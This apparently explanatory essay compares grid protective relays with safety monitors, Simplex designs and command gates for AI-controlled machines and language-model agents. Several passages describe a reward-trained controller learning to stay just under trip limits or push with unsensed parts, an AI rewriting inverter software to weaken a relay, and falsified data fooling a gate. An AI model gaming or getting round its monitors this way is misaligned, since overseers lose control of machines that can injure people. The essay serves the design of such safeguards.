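Most of these relays followed their settings, so more accurate relays would not have helped. The trips also spared most of the equipment from damage, so power could be restored sooner. The engineers had misjudged the range of conditions in which the settings made sense. A later NERC standard generally requires line relays not to trip at 150% of the load that the line can carry for about four hours, even when the voltage is down to 85% of normal. This shortened the backup reach of some relays, so the industry gave up a little dependability for more security against false trips.

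The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with high voltage. The expert panel that investigated it for Europe's grid operators found a chain of disconnections, each making the next more likely.

Generators help control voltage by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Just before 12:33, a transformer connecting power plants near Granada to the grid tripped because the voltage on the plants' side had passed the relay's limit. The voltage on the other side, the 400-kilovolt grid, was still within its permitted range. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the grid voltage rose when they disconnected. More plants then tripped in Badajoz, Seville and elsewhere, and the voltage rose again.

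Spain lost more than 2,000 megawatts of generation in about 20 seconds. The frequency fell, and frequency relays began to disconnect customers, as intended. But disconnecting customers leaves the lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The links to France tripped and the whole peninsula lost power, less than half a minute after the trip near Granada.

The Spanish government's inquiry concluded that some plants had disconnected improperly, before the voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to. Others had good reason to trip, because high voltage can destroy a plant's insulation. Each relay protected only one plant, and tripping was the cautious choice for that plant, but the grid as a whole needed the plants to stay connected a little longer.

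Large electricity users can cause similar trouble. Texas RE describes how about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load in Virginia dropped off the grid when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest assessment, reported two such reductions of more than 1,000 megawatts each in 2025. These incidents did not cause blackouts, but they involve the same weakness, which is that many separate devices respond identically to one dip in voltage.

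Voting can't prevent this. In both blackouts, relays on different lines and at different plants gave the same result because the disturbance was real and widespread. If a company installs identical trip devices on a thousand AI-controlled machines, a brief voltage dip that crosses the limit on one machine will probably cross it on many others, and all of them may stop at the same moment.

### How nuisance trips lead people to bypass protection

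If a trip device keeps stopping people's work for no visible reason, they reset it without checking why it tripped, raise its limit or bypass it.

Grid operators feel this pressure too. ReliabilityFirst describes a tendency to put equipment back into service quickly after a trip, without thorough diagnosis, because everyone wants the power back. The same problem can then cause a second misoperation. ReliabilityFirst recommends speeding up the investigation, for example by arranging in advance for the outage time that troubleshooting needs.

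Raising a limit or adding a delay can be sound. When noise on a communications channel causes false trips, WECC suggests a short delay to ride through it, as long as the protection can still clear a fault within the maximum safe time. The delay is acceptable because its limit is calculated from what the equipment can withstand, not from how much trouble the false trips have caused.

Factory workers often bypass protective devices, such as guard doors that stop a machine when someone opens them. A survey published in 2006 by the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time, and that bypassing played a part in about a quarter of accidents at these machines. The estimates come from questionnaires, not inspections, so the exact figures are uncertain, but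 they would have to be far too high for the problem to be small.

The workers usually had practical reasons for defeating the interlocks. A closed guard can make it hard to watch the tool, clear a jam or set up a new job, and each stop delays the work. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, designers should consider why someone would want to defeat an interlock, as well as how to make that difficult. A slow-speed mode for setting up a machine with the guard open removes one of the main motives.

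Even occasional bypassing can outweigh the gains from making relays more reliable. Take the single relay that misses 1% of faults, and suppose operators bypass it 5% of the time. If faults are equally likely at any time, the chance of missing one becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Two-of-three voting with the same bypassing lowers this only to about 5%. The true figure may be higher, since people are most tempted to bypass a trip when the machine is behaving strangely.

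A trip layer is less dependable if false trips lead people to bypass it, which affects the choice between voting schemes. Requiring two relays to agree before tripping doubles the chance of a missed fault from 1% to 2%, but it cuts false trips from two a year to one in 25 years. If that is enough to stop people from bypassing the device, the two-relay scheme misses about a third as many faults as a single relay that operators switch off one day in twenty.

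Bypasses can also be accidental. Technicians open test switches to isolate a relay while they work on it, and sometimes forget to close them. In the West, mistakes left behind by crews caused 65 misoperations in five years, only one of which was a failure to trip during a fault. That count may miss some open test switches, because an open switch has no noticeable effect until a fault occurs, and someone may close it before then. WECC recommends an alarm in the control room whenever a relay is running on temporary test settings. A trip layer on an AI-controlled machine could use the same alarm for any bypass, along with a timer that restores the protection automatically.

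Real dangers are rare, so false trips can easily outnumber correct ones. In the earlier example of the heated tank, the AI controller issued a dangerous command once in ten years. If there are also 100 harmless disturbances a year and the trip acts on 2% of them, operators will go through about 20 false trips for every real one. By then they may have stopped checking. (Monitors of an AI model's behaviour are subject to the same arithmetic.)

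The controller can also increase the number of nuisance trips even when the relay works perfectly. A controller rewarded for output may learn to run equipment close to its limits. The feeder relay with a pickup of 400 amperes, for example, does not trip when a surge adds 50 amperes to a normal load of 300. But if an AI controller has learned to load the feeder to 370 amperes, the same surge raises the current to 420, and the relay trips after about 14 seconds.

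This looks like an oversensitive relay to the people in charge, and raising the pickup to 450 amperes will stop the trips for a while. It will also give the controller another 50 amperes. If the controller then loads the feeder to 420 amperes, the trips will come back, and someone will ask again to raise the pickup. After enough increases, the pickup could be higher than the smallest fault current on the feeder.

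## Which harmful AI actions would a relay miss?

A relay misses any harmful action that keeps the quantities it measures within their limits. A feeder relay with a 400-ampere pickup does not trip at 390 amperes, whether the current drives a pump filling a reservoir or one flooding a cellar.

Relays do well on grids partly because short circuits are unusually easy to protect against. Four premises usually hold:

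1. A measurable quantity separates a fault from normal use. The feeder carries 300 amperes on an ordinary day and 4,000 during a fault, which leaves plenty of room for a pickup in between.
2. The network's layout shows where the fault is. Current flows from the source to the fault, so the relays that measure it mark out a path that ends there.
3. A backup trip farther up is costly but sufficient. If the feeder's breaker sticks, the upstream breaker blacks out five healthy feeders as well, but it does stop the fault.
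4. The fault does not react to the settings. A fallen branch draws the same current whether the pickup is 400 amperes or 500.

An AI controller can do harm in ways that break all four.

### Three harmful actions

These cases are invented, but the machines are ordinary.

**A robot arm presses too hard.** An AI model controls a factory arm that can lift 15 kilograms. It miscalculates where a worker is standing and presses the gripper into the worker's chest with 150 newtons of force, about the weight of the arm's maximum load. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, limits a steady press on the chest to 140 newtons. The arm's motors may draw no more current than when lifting a box, so a relay that trips on high current might not trip.

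**A dosing valve is wrong but within range.** Suppose a model sets the valve that adds chlorine to a town's drinking water, with a target of 2 milligrams per litre. At night, 200 cubic metres of water pass through the plant each hour and need 400 grams of chlorine. At the morning peak, 1,000 cubic metres pass through each hour and need 2,000 grams. If the model uses the morning setting at night, the water leaves with 10 milligrams per litre, five times the target. A relay that checks only the valve's position would miss this, because the valve is in the same position every morning.

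**A sequence of permitted switching commands causes harm.** Two lines feed a district with a hospital, and either can carry the whole load. A model opens the breaker on one line so that a crew can replace an insulator. While the crew is still at work, the model opens the breaker on the other line for a scheduled test, and the district loses power. Operators give both commands every month, and each is safe as long as the other line is in service.

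### How the premises fare

In the valve case, the concentration of chlorine in the outgoing water does separate harm from normal use. But it is not an electrical quantity and can't be detected at the valve, so a relay on the valve's motor would miss the harm.

The obvious quantity for the arm's relay to monitor is force, which a sensor in the wrist can measure. A force limit works if the arm only packs boxes. If it must also push connectors into sockets with 200 newtons, no single limit both permits the work and protects the worker.

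In the switching case, opening the first line doubles the current on the second, but that current stays within the line's rating and later drops to zero. An undervoltage relay would detect the blackout only after it had happened.

Locating the problem is harder still. A high chlorine reading doesn't show whether the valve is too far open, the flow meter is wrong or an earlier stage of treatment has also added chlorine, and the water has moved on by the time anyone finds out. A wrist sensor measures force at the gripper, so it misses an elbow that pins someone against a post. Torque sensors in every joint would cover more of the arm. In the switching error, the harm comes from the combination of the two breakers, so a device that monitors one line has only half of the information.

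*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act over many steps, describes how errors can build up from one step to the next and how hazards can come from gaps in a system's specification as well as from failed components. The hazard in the hospital's district arose even though every component worked.

Backup protection depends on the assumption that disconnecting more equipment eventually ends the harm. Cutting all power to the arm stops it from pressing harder, but its brakes may lock with the worker still pinned. Closing the chlorine valve ends the overdose but also stops disinfection, so the plant would have to stop the water too and supply the town from storage. Backup would make things worse at the hospital, because open breakers are causing the harm and a relay can only open more of them.

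The last premise fails only for some controllers. A crashed program or a loose sensor doesn't react to a relay's settings, and neither does a branch. But a model rewarded for output may learn to avoid trips, as in the heated tank example. If the force limit is 140 newtons, a model controlling an arm might learn to be gentle, but it might also learn to work at 135 newtons or to push with a part of the arm that has no sensor. If the chlorine relay waits ten minutes before tripping, so that brief peaks don't set it off, it would miss nine-minute bursts.

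Past trips are also a poorer guide to future failures when an AI controls the machine. A utility can learn from old fault records because branches fall on power lines in much the same way each year, but an AI model that is updated every few months may fail in new ways after each update.

### Fallen wires that draw too little current

Grid engineers have faced a version of this problem for decades. When a broken wire lands on dry ground, or a branch rests against a live wire, the current may be too small to stand out from the load. Engineers call this a *high-impedance fault*, and in these cases the first premise fails.

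A fallen power line can carry too little current to trip an ordinary overcurrent relay, so the wire stays live on the ground. *Recent Utility Experience with High Impedance Fault Detection* (Chai, Parsick and colleagues, 2020) describes efforts by Pepco, a utility in the Washington, D.C., area, to detect such faults, and puts the current from a fallen wire at up to about 100 amperes. Carl Benner, a research engineer at Texas A&M, says in an undated GE Grid Solutions article that there are no good statistics, but that line crews find up to a third or a half of fallen wires still live when they arrive.

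A very small current can start a fire. Engineers from the Californian utility PG&E and from Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories staged 22 faults on two feeders while they were serving customers. Fitzgerald, Tuccillo and colleagues (2025), in *New Revealing of High-Impedance Fault Testing on Normally Loaded Distribution Feeders*, report that one branch caught fire after 12 minutes at 0.25 amperes. At 7,200 volts that is 1,800 watts, slightly more than a typical space heater uses. The example feeder's pickup is 1,600 times that current.

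Engineers can't set the pickup that low when the load is hundreds of amperes. On some networks, they can measure current leaking to ground separately from the load, which allows a much lower limit. But switching customers' equipment on and off can also disturb that measurement and cause false trips.

Engineers instead look for the irregular distortion that an electric arc causes in the current. Pepco's relays measure how much of the current is at frequencies other than the grid's 60 hertz and check whether that amount varies randomly. They trip for a fallen wire only if there was also a surge or a sudden loss of load within the previous two minutes, since a breaking wire usually causes one or the other.

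Over 17 months, about 780 of these relays tripped a total of 42 times for suspected fallen wires. Crews found a wire down in 29 cases, another fault, such as a balloon or a burnt connection, in 6, and nothing in 7. Chai and colleagues report a 70% success rate, or 83% if the other faults count. The study counted only trips, so these rates don't show what share of fallen wires the relays caught.

The Pennsylvania utility PPL has figures closer to a detection rate. *Practical Experience With High-Impedance Fault Detection in Distribution Systems* (Kistler, Heleniak and colleagues, 2022) examines 33 known high-impedance faults. The protection tripped automatically for 10, operators disconnected 21 after an alarm, and the system missed 2. In 8 other cases the algorithm operated but nobody found a high-impedance fault. The count would not include a fault that nobody reported and no relay detected,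 so the true detection rate could be lower than 31 in 33.

PPL's equipment trips automatically only if the alarm comes within 15 minutes after a breaker has tripped and reclosed, a sequence that often accompanies a falling wire. Otherwise the operator waits for another sign, such as a customer's call about sparks. This reduces false trips, but it leaves people to handle about two-thirds of the known faults.

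PG&E accepts more trips because the danger is wildfire. Its equipment tripped 217 times for suspected fallen wires in 2025, and the company judged that 45 of those trips probably prevented fires, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). The other 172 weren't necessarily mistakes, since a live wire that falls in wet grass might never start a fire.

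PG&E also makes ordinary relays faster on dangerous days. Filsinger Energy Partners puts the resulting reduction in fire starts at 65% in one place and 69% in another. Crews find no cause for 31.9% of the outages from these fast settings. In 2026 PG&E is testing on ten circuits a version with no intentional delay. It shortens a fault from nine cycles to four and cuts the energy released by up to 55%, but several devices may trip for the same fault. Giving up some coordination to prevent fires seems sensible in a dry forest, but it would be a poor trade in Manhattan.

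Other remedies detect the broken wire instead of the fault current. PG&E uses smart meters to detect partial voltage at customers' homes, and in 2025 it disconnected lines 72 times based on these readings. Another approach compares measurements taken at the same instant at several points on the feeder. *A Novel Open Phase Detection Method with Synchronized Phasors for Distribution Systems* (2026) proposes such a method, but notes that utilities often can't install enough measuring points on a long feeder.

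Fitzgerald and colleagues found that methods based on irregular arcing can respond too late to a branch on a wire. For the first several minutes the branch behaves like a heater, steaming and then charring, while the current stays small and smooth. They propose an alarm when four conditions hold together for ten seconds:

- The power flowing to ground from one of the three wires is at least 5% above its recent average.
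- The corresponding figure for each of the other two wires is at least 2% below its average.
- The increase is almost entirely real power, as it would be in a heater.
- The current to ground is below 2 amperes.

The rule detected every branch fault from the second and third days of testing. But the researchers developed it from the same series of tests and don't report how often it would raise a false alarm in a normal year.

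*Understanding Ground Fault Detection Sensitivity and Ways to Mitigate Safety Hazards* (2019) concludes that no single economical technology can guarantee detection of every high-impedance ground fault, such as one caused by a fallen wire. Even so, a fallen wire is easier to detect than a valve in the wrong one of its everyday positions, because an arc or a charring branch leaves some physical trace in the current and the valve leaves none.

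### Inverters that hold the current down

The second difficulty comes from solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines, which feed the grid through *inverters*, electronic converters that produce alternating current. A conventional generator, a heavy spinning machine, often delivers five or more times its rated current into a fault, but an inverter delivers at most twice its rated current because more would overheat its semiconductors. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (Slane and Mate, 2026) identifies this low fault current as a main reason why protection fails to act.

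*Fault Contributions From Inverter-Based Resources* (Nagpal, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) examined about 30 recorded events and put the usual limit lower, at 1.0 to 1.3 times the rated current.

Suppose the example feeder's only source is rated at 300 amperes. A conventional generator might supply 1,500 amperes to a fault, and the relay would trip in about 0.52 seconds. An inverter limited to 1.2 times its rating would supply 360 amperes, which is below the relay's 400-ampere pickup, so the relay would never trip.

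Inverters can also obscure where the fault is. A relay often finds a fault's direction by comparing the timing of the unbalanced parts of the current and voltage. With conventional generators, the current leads the voltage by about 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle, when the fault is ahead of the relay. In August 2014, a fault struck the line connecting a 170-megawatt wind farm to the grid. Nagpal and colleagues found that the current from the wind farm led by 155 degrees. The current was large enough to measure, but the relay at the wind farm's end did not detect that the fault was on its own line and identified the wrong wire as faulty. It tripped only after the relay at the other end sent it a signal.

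Sometimes a relay has hardly any current left to measure after a fault. PAC World's *Centralized Protection Protection* describes a wind farm whose output fell almost to zero within about two cycles of a fault.

Engineers have good remedies for this problem, at least on major lines. In *Study of the Protection Improvements for a Weak Grid Area*, Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated faults on a 180-mile Florida transmission line and replayed them to real relays in a laboratory. The distance and directional elements failed when inverters were the only source, but the differential element worked in every test. A report for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that the industry regards differential protection as the most reliable main scheme for weak grids, even though it depends on a communications link.

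Another remedy is to supply the missing current. The National Laboratory of the Rockies suggests converting retired power plants into *synchronous condensers*, spinning machines that no longer generate power but still supply current to a fault as a generator would.

A third option is to change the inverters. In the Florida study, the relays worked properly when Wang and colleagues substituted inverters that supply unbalanced current as IEEE 2800, a 2022 standard, requires. The researchers think this is more practical than redoing the relay settings for every new solar farm. But Slane and Mate note that the standard isn't mandatory in the US unless a state or other authority adopts it.

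Software determines how an inverter responds to a fault. *Impact of Grid-Forming Inverters on Protective Relays* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2025) compared two ways of limiting the current in a newer kind of inverter that can set the grid's voltage itself. Capping the requested current disrupted the directional elements that rely on unbalanced current. Making the inverter behave as if a large coil were in series with it kept those elements working, but could still cause errors in elements that compare the current before and after the fault.

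A relay can have its own current transformers, wiring and battery, and still fail because someone changed the software in an inverter many kilometres away. If an AI model could rewrite that software, it could weaken the relay without touching it. The five-part separation described earlier leaves this gap because it stops the controller from tampering with the relay's measurements, but doesn't stop it from changing what the relay measures.

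### Time delays need a place and a scale

Time delays can coordinate protective devices only if the harm has a location and degrees of severity. The location allows the nearest device to trip first, and the degrees of severity allow the delay to shorten as the danger grows.

The robot arm has a usable scale, which is force. Its designers could slow the arm at 100 newtons, stop it at 140, and cut power to the motors if the force hadn't fallen 0.2 seconds later. The valve has a usable scale too, since a slight excess of chlorine is tolerable for hours but a large one isn't. An inverse-time curve would suit the valve quite well, though it would not determine which part of the plant to shut down.

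In the switching case, the second command is no larger than the first, and waiting half a second before responding would reveal nothing new and let the harm go on longer. Suppose the utility has one monitor for each substation, another for the region and a third for the whole company. All three could detect that something is wrong, but no measured quantity determines which should act first. Ranking them by hand, with the narrowest first, may be reasonable, but the narrowest monitor is also the least likely to cover both commands.

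A designer can apply the relay's independence, fixed limits and testing to many machines, but its time coordination only to harms that resemble a fault.

### False trips when a device has to judge meaning

False trips would remain a problem even if someone solved coordination. When an overcurrent relay trips needlessly, engineers can usually compare the recorded current with the relay's trip curve and find the wrong setting or wire. They would have no such curve for a device that trips when a command is harmful in its context, such as a chlorine dose that is wrong for that night's water or an order to open a breaker that should stay closed because a crew is at work elsewhere. The device would probably need a trained model, and after each trip two competent engineers could disagree about whether it was false.

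Such a device also has to examine many harmless actions. Suppose a company's AI controllers take a million actions a day and one of them is harmful. A device that detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless ones would stop about 1,000 harmless actions a day.

- True trips: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 per day.
- False trips: 999,999 × 0.001 = about 1,000 per day.

About 1,000 false trips accompany each true one. Better detection hardly helps, because even a device that caught every harmful action would trip falsely 1,000 times for each success. The false alarm rate is what matters:

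| Harmless actions wrongly stopped | False trips per day | False trips for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 |

Pepco's relays had 7 unexplained trips in 1,105 relay-years of service, or one per relay every 158 years. Even so, Chai and colleagues say such a system must be biased against false trips, since too many would lead people to shut it down. If the AI company had 1,000 machines, each would trip falsely about once a day.

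CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors. An operator could have people review each alarm before tripping the relay. At two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 alarms a day would take 33 hours of work, enough for about four full-time reviewers, who together would find roughly one real problem a day.

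A second automatic check looks more promising. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it would cut the 1,000 false trips to 1 and still catch 98% of the harmful actions. But two models trained on similar data will tend to misjudge the same unusual commands. If they share a tenth of their false alarms, about 101 false trips would remain.

The detection rate is also hard to verify. Harmless actions are plentiful, so the company could check within a few days of operation whether the false alarm rate is close to one in a million. But to show with 95% confidence that the device catches at least 99% of harmful actions, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. If one harmful action occurred each day, this would take most of a year, and the company would need another way to identify every harmful action in that time. In practice, the company would stage the examples, and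 staged errors may be easier for the device to recognize than real ones.

An automatic trip can sometimes catch rare harms. The digital overcurrent relay described earlier updates its calculation 480 times a second, or about 41 million times a day, and may go years between faults. Successive measurements aren't independent, so this isn't a fair comparison of odds. But the relay rarely trips falsely, because the normal current of 300 amperes is so far below the fault current of 4,000. To get similar reliability on an AI-controlled machine, designers would need to find a quantity with a similar gap between normal and harmful operation.

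### Limits closer to the harm

Relays can often catch harmful actions they would otherwise miss if they measure whatever would hurt someone, rather than the motor. A device that measures force, speed, temperature or cumulative dose doesn't have to interpret the controller's command, and a technician can test it with a weight, a thermometer or a sample of known concentration.

For the arm, this means torque sensors in the joints and a lower speed limit whenever someone is within reach. Factory robots are commonly limited to 0.25 metres per second while a technician programs them at close range. An arm moving at a quarter of the speed collides with a sixteenth of the energy. For the water plant, it means a chlorine analyser in the outlet pipe, wired to stop both the dosing and the outflow.

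These limits miss harmful actions that stay below them. A press of 100 newtons is within the limit for the chest but could injure a face. A knife can cut with very little force, so limits on force and speed wouldn't reliably protect the toddler in the earlier robot tests. The chlorine analyser won't detect a different chemical in the tank. When someone switches off a hospital's district, there is no force, temperature or dose to measure.

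*Limits on rates and totals* catch errors that build up. The plant normally uses 3.2 kilograms of chlorine in an eight-hour night, so a separate meter could stop the dosing at 4 kilograms. With the wrong setting, the valve would reach that total in two hours. The town would still get two hours of overdosed water, instead of eight, so the limit should supplement the analyser, not replace it. Relays on large motors already limit the number of starts per hour in a similar way, because one start is harmless but several in a row overheat the windings.

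A relay that limits a total would miss any harm done within that limit, and one that limits a rate would miss a slow drift. Because both set only upper limits, neither would trip if the model used the night setting in the morning and the water got too little chlorine to disinfect it properly. Limits on totals can also fail across many machines, since a hundred pumps could each stay within their own limit and together empty a reservoir.

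*Requiring two conditions before a dangerous step* solves the hospital case almost completely. The command to open the second breaker can pass through a contact that closes only while the first line is in service. If the first line is out, the model's command has no effect, even if repeated. The second line's protective relay must bypass this contact, because if that line falls on a road, its breaker has to open even if the hospital loses power.

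Someone has to foresee each dangerous combination. Ten lines form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and some combinations are dangerous only in winter or while a particular transformer is out. The conditions must also come from separate sources. If the contact relies on the AI controller to report that the first line is in service, the second condition adds very little protection.

*Permission that lapses unless renewed* limits how long a bad controller can act. A dead-man's pedal does this on a train, stopping it if the driver collapses. At the utility, a person could give the model one hour of authority to switch the first line. The permission would then expire before the second command, and whoever was deciding whether to renew it could notice that the first line was still open.

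If a permission lasts an hour, the relay won't stop harm the AI does within that hour. Shorter permissions reduce this harm, but one that lapses every ten minutes needs 48 renewals in an eight-hour shift, and after a week people will renew it without looking. If software renews it automatically, the time limit protects only against that software stopping. The machine must also be safe when the permission runs out, and an arm holding an engine block over a workbench may not be.

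These measures would catch most of what goes wrong in the three cases, without any device having to judge what a command means. They would miss a hospital robot that moves slowly and gently, has up-to-date permission, and brings the wrong tablets to the right bed, because catching that error requires comparing the tablets with the prescription.

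## Can a rule-based check on an AI controller's commands catch what a relay misses?

A hospital robot that brings a patient the wrong tablets draws normal current and moves gently, so a relay would not trip, but a short program could catch the error. The program would scan the code on the tablets, look up the patient's prescription, and keep the tray locked if the two didn't match. Like a relay's trip curve, this rule is not learned, and a pharmacist could read and test it.

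Engineers build rule-based checks in two main ways. A *command gate* checks each command before it reaches the equipment and passes or blocks it. The *Simplex* design monitors the machine and switches to a simpler controller when the machine gets close to danger. Either can catch errors that a relay would miss, but both need more information than a relay and can fail when that information is wrong.

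### How Simplex works

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, pioneered Simplex in the 1990s as a way to try out new control software on machines where a mistake could do damage. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three components:

- The *high-performance controller* runs the machine most of the time. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to trust it.
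- The *safe controller* is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers can analyse its behaviour. Sometimes all it does is bring the machine to a halt.
- The *safety monitor* checks the machine's state many times a second and determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

The monitor's *switching rule* depends on what the safe controller can do. Suppose the safe controller of a delivery vehicle can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It then needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 40 metres to stop from 20. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle may travel another 1 or 2 metres before the brakes go on. The monitor therefore has to switch when an obstacle is still 11 metres away at the lower speed, or 42 at the higher. If it waited until 30 metres at the higher speed, it would detect the danger correctly but too late for the safe controller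 to prevent a crash.

A relay can only remove power, which takes very little equipment. This is an advantage when the power itself is the danger. A Simplex system keeps the machine powered and under control, so it also suits machines that would fall or crash without power. But its sensors, processor, power supply and motors must all be working when danger arises. It also usually hands control back automatically, whereas a traditional lockout relay stays latched until someone resets it.

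*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the Simplex design with much larger AI models. Simplex would be the final safeguard in vehicles, drones and robots that use language and vision models.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems. One balances a rod on the end of a motor-driven arm, which has to keep swinging to hold the rod upright. Its high-performance controller is a neural network with 769 parameters, and its safe controller is a standard formula.

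Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculates

xᵀPx

where x is a list of four values (the angles and speeds of the rod and the arm, measured from the balanced position) and P is a fixed table of 16 numbers that weights them. The result is near 0 when the rod is balanced. The researchers chose P so that the safe controller should be able to recover the rod whenever the result is below 1. If it reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller, and it switches back only when the result has fallen to 0.1. The gap keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly, just as an overcurrent relay resets at a lower current than its pickup. The monitor also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time.

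When the researchers gave the system a strong push, the network drove the rod toward instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which recovered the rod, and the network then took over again.

This isn't quite a guarantee, because the monitor checks only the present state, and a single bad command could move the rod beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues note that the monitor should test the predicted next state, but they left this out because the processor had little spare computing time and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Leaving it out is reasonable for a pendulum, but less so for a controller that changes with every update.

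The second system is a small rover that drives itself through a 20-metre course of corridors. Its network steers using distances from a laser scanner, which the monitor also uses. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the rover gets closer still, the monitor stops it until a person acknowledges the stop.

The limits held in three tests. The researchers drove the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, the monitor slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end without a collision.

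In both systems the network and the monitor share one chip, and a hypervisor separates them. The monitor's side controls the motors and reads the sensors the monitor relies on, so the network can't falsify those readings or bypass the monitor without breaking the hypervisor. The arrangement protects less well against a broken sensor, because the network gets the same readings and a faulty laser scanner could give both wrong data.

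### When may the safety layer use the AI's output?

Simplex systems can also stop too often. An earlier design for cars brakes for any obstacle its laser detects, even a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the lane markings the AI detects to select which obstacles to brake for. Safety standards normally prohibit this, because a fault in the AI could then disable the layer meant to catch that fault.

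Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use information from an AI function only when that function is independent of the one being checked, meaning that a fault in either can't spread to the other. The safety layer can therefore use lane detection when checking for missed obstacles, but not a program that prepares sensor data for the obstacle detector, because one fault in that program could make both the detector and the safety layer miss the same car.

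Even permitted sharing has a cost. Suppose a lane error causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 50% of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 20% of the time. (The percentages are illustrative.) If the AI makes both errors at once, the chance of an accident is:

- 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 55% with no safety layer.
- 10% with a fully separate safety layer, which catches the missed obstacle but not the lane error.
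- 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 19% with the sharing design.

The proof also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so one dirty lens could affect both. This is a real loss of independence, though fewer needless stops may well justify it on a road, where drivers would otherwise switch the system off.

### Gates for commands from language models

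A language model that runs a power grid issues commands such as "open this breaker" much less often than a robot's controller moves a joint, so there is time to check each command before it takes effect.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the model can only propose actions from a fixed list, with parameters such as the breaker's number. A separate program, which contains no language model, checks each proposal against its rules and returns "allow" or "deny". A persuasive argument can't change the result, because the program doesn't process arguments. If the program is correct and every command has to pass through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action, but an action the rules permit can still do harm.

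Some gates check little more than the command itself. *APEXA* (2026) describes a language-model agent for a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Before any motor moves, fixed code checks the limit switches, the target position, the speed, the duration, and whether the move would cover more than half the motor's range. Tests of these checks used a simulated motor controller.

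Such limits would miss the switching error that cut off a hospital in the earlier example, because each command was normal on its own. To catch it, a gate has to calculate what a command would do to the grid in its present condition. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) recommends having the language model plan, an established program do the physics, and a gate check the result. The agents still need supervision, since one of the paper's agents, working with such tools, repaired 17 of 39 simulated grid problems.

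### A gate with a model of the grid

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a gate of this kind on a standard model grid with 14 buses (connection points), five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The agent may change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. For each proposal, the gate:

1. Checks that the command has the right form and refers to real equipment.
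2. Applies it to a *digital twin*, a computer model of the grid in its current state, and calculates the resulting power flows.
3. Checks that the grid stays connected, that no line exceeds its rating, that the generators stay within their limits, and that not too many customers lose power.
4. Releases the command if it passes. Otherwise nothing happens on the grid, and a person or a separate certified controller gets a list of the limits it would have broken.

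This would solve the hospital problem without a list of the dangerous pairs of lines. When the model sent a command to open the second breaker, the twin would show a district without power, and the gate would reject the command. The calculation typically took 0.18 milliseconds on the small grid.

Rafy ran 500 trials that simulated an attack on the agent. A random generator, not a language model, produced the proposals, and 421 were unsafe. A check on form alone let through all 421, a filter for suspicious text let through 210, and TwinGridShield let through none.

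That zero means less than it seems to, because Rafy used the same grid model to label the actions as safe or unsafe. It shows that the program follows its own rules. The more useful experiment made the gate's data wrong and counted how many unsafe actions it then approved:

| Size of error | Customers' demand wrong in either direction | Line ratings too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
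| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Suppose the records put a line's rating at 100 megawatts, but it can safely carry only 80. A command that would load it to 90 passes the check and overloads the line by an eighth. Errors in demand did less damage because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the rating errors all went in the same direction.

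Planners often set line ratings consistently too high, for example by assuming cooler weather than the lines actually get. A gate could allow for this by subtracting a margin from every rating, but it would then reject some safe commands.

### When the agent and the gate share false data

TwinGridShield's data was wrong by accident, but Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, asked what happens when someone falsifies the data that both the agent and the gate use.

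The study simulates a standard 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations that can together produce 8.13 megawatts. At midday their output can push the voltage too high, so the operator limits how much they may export. The agent asks to relax some of these limits, and the gate must check whether the voltage would stay at or below 105% of normal everywhere on the feeder. Xia deliberately made the 1,654 requests difficult to judge. The safe ones would bring the highest voltage to between 104% and 104.95%, and the unsafe ones to between 105.05% and 106.5%.

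A feeder has few sensors, so the operator must estimate most of the voltages. The estimate combines a few direct measurements, demand forecasts, and data that the solar installations report through their vendors' cloud services. The ordinary gate adds the voltage rise that its grid model predicts to this estimate and compares the total with the limit. It also runs two statistical tests for bad data.

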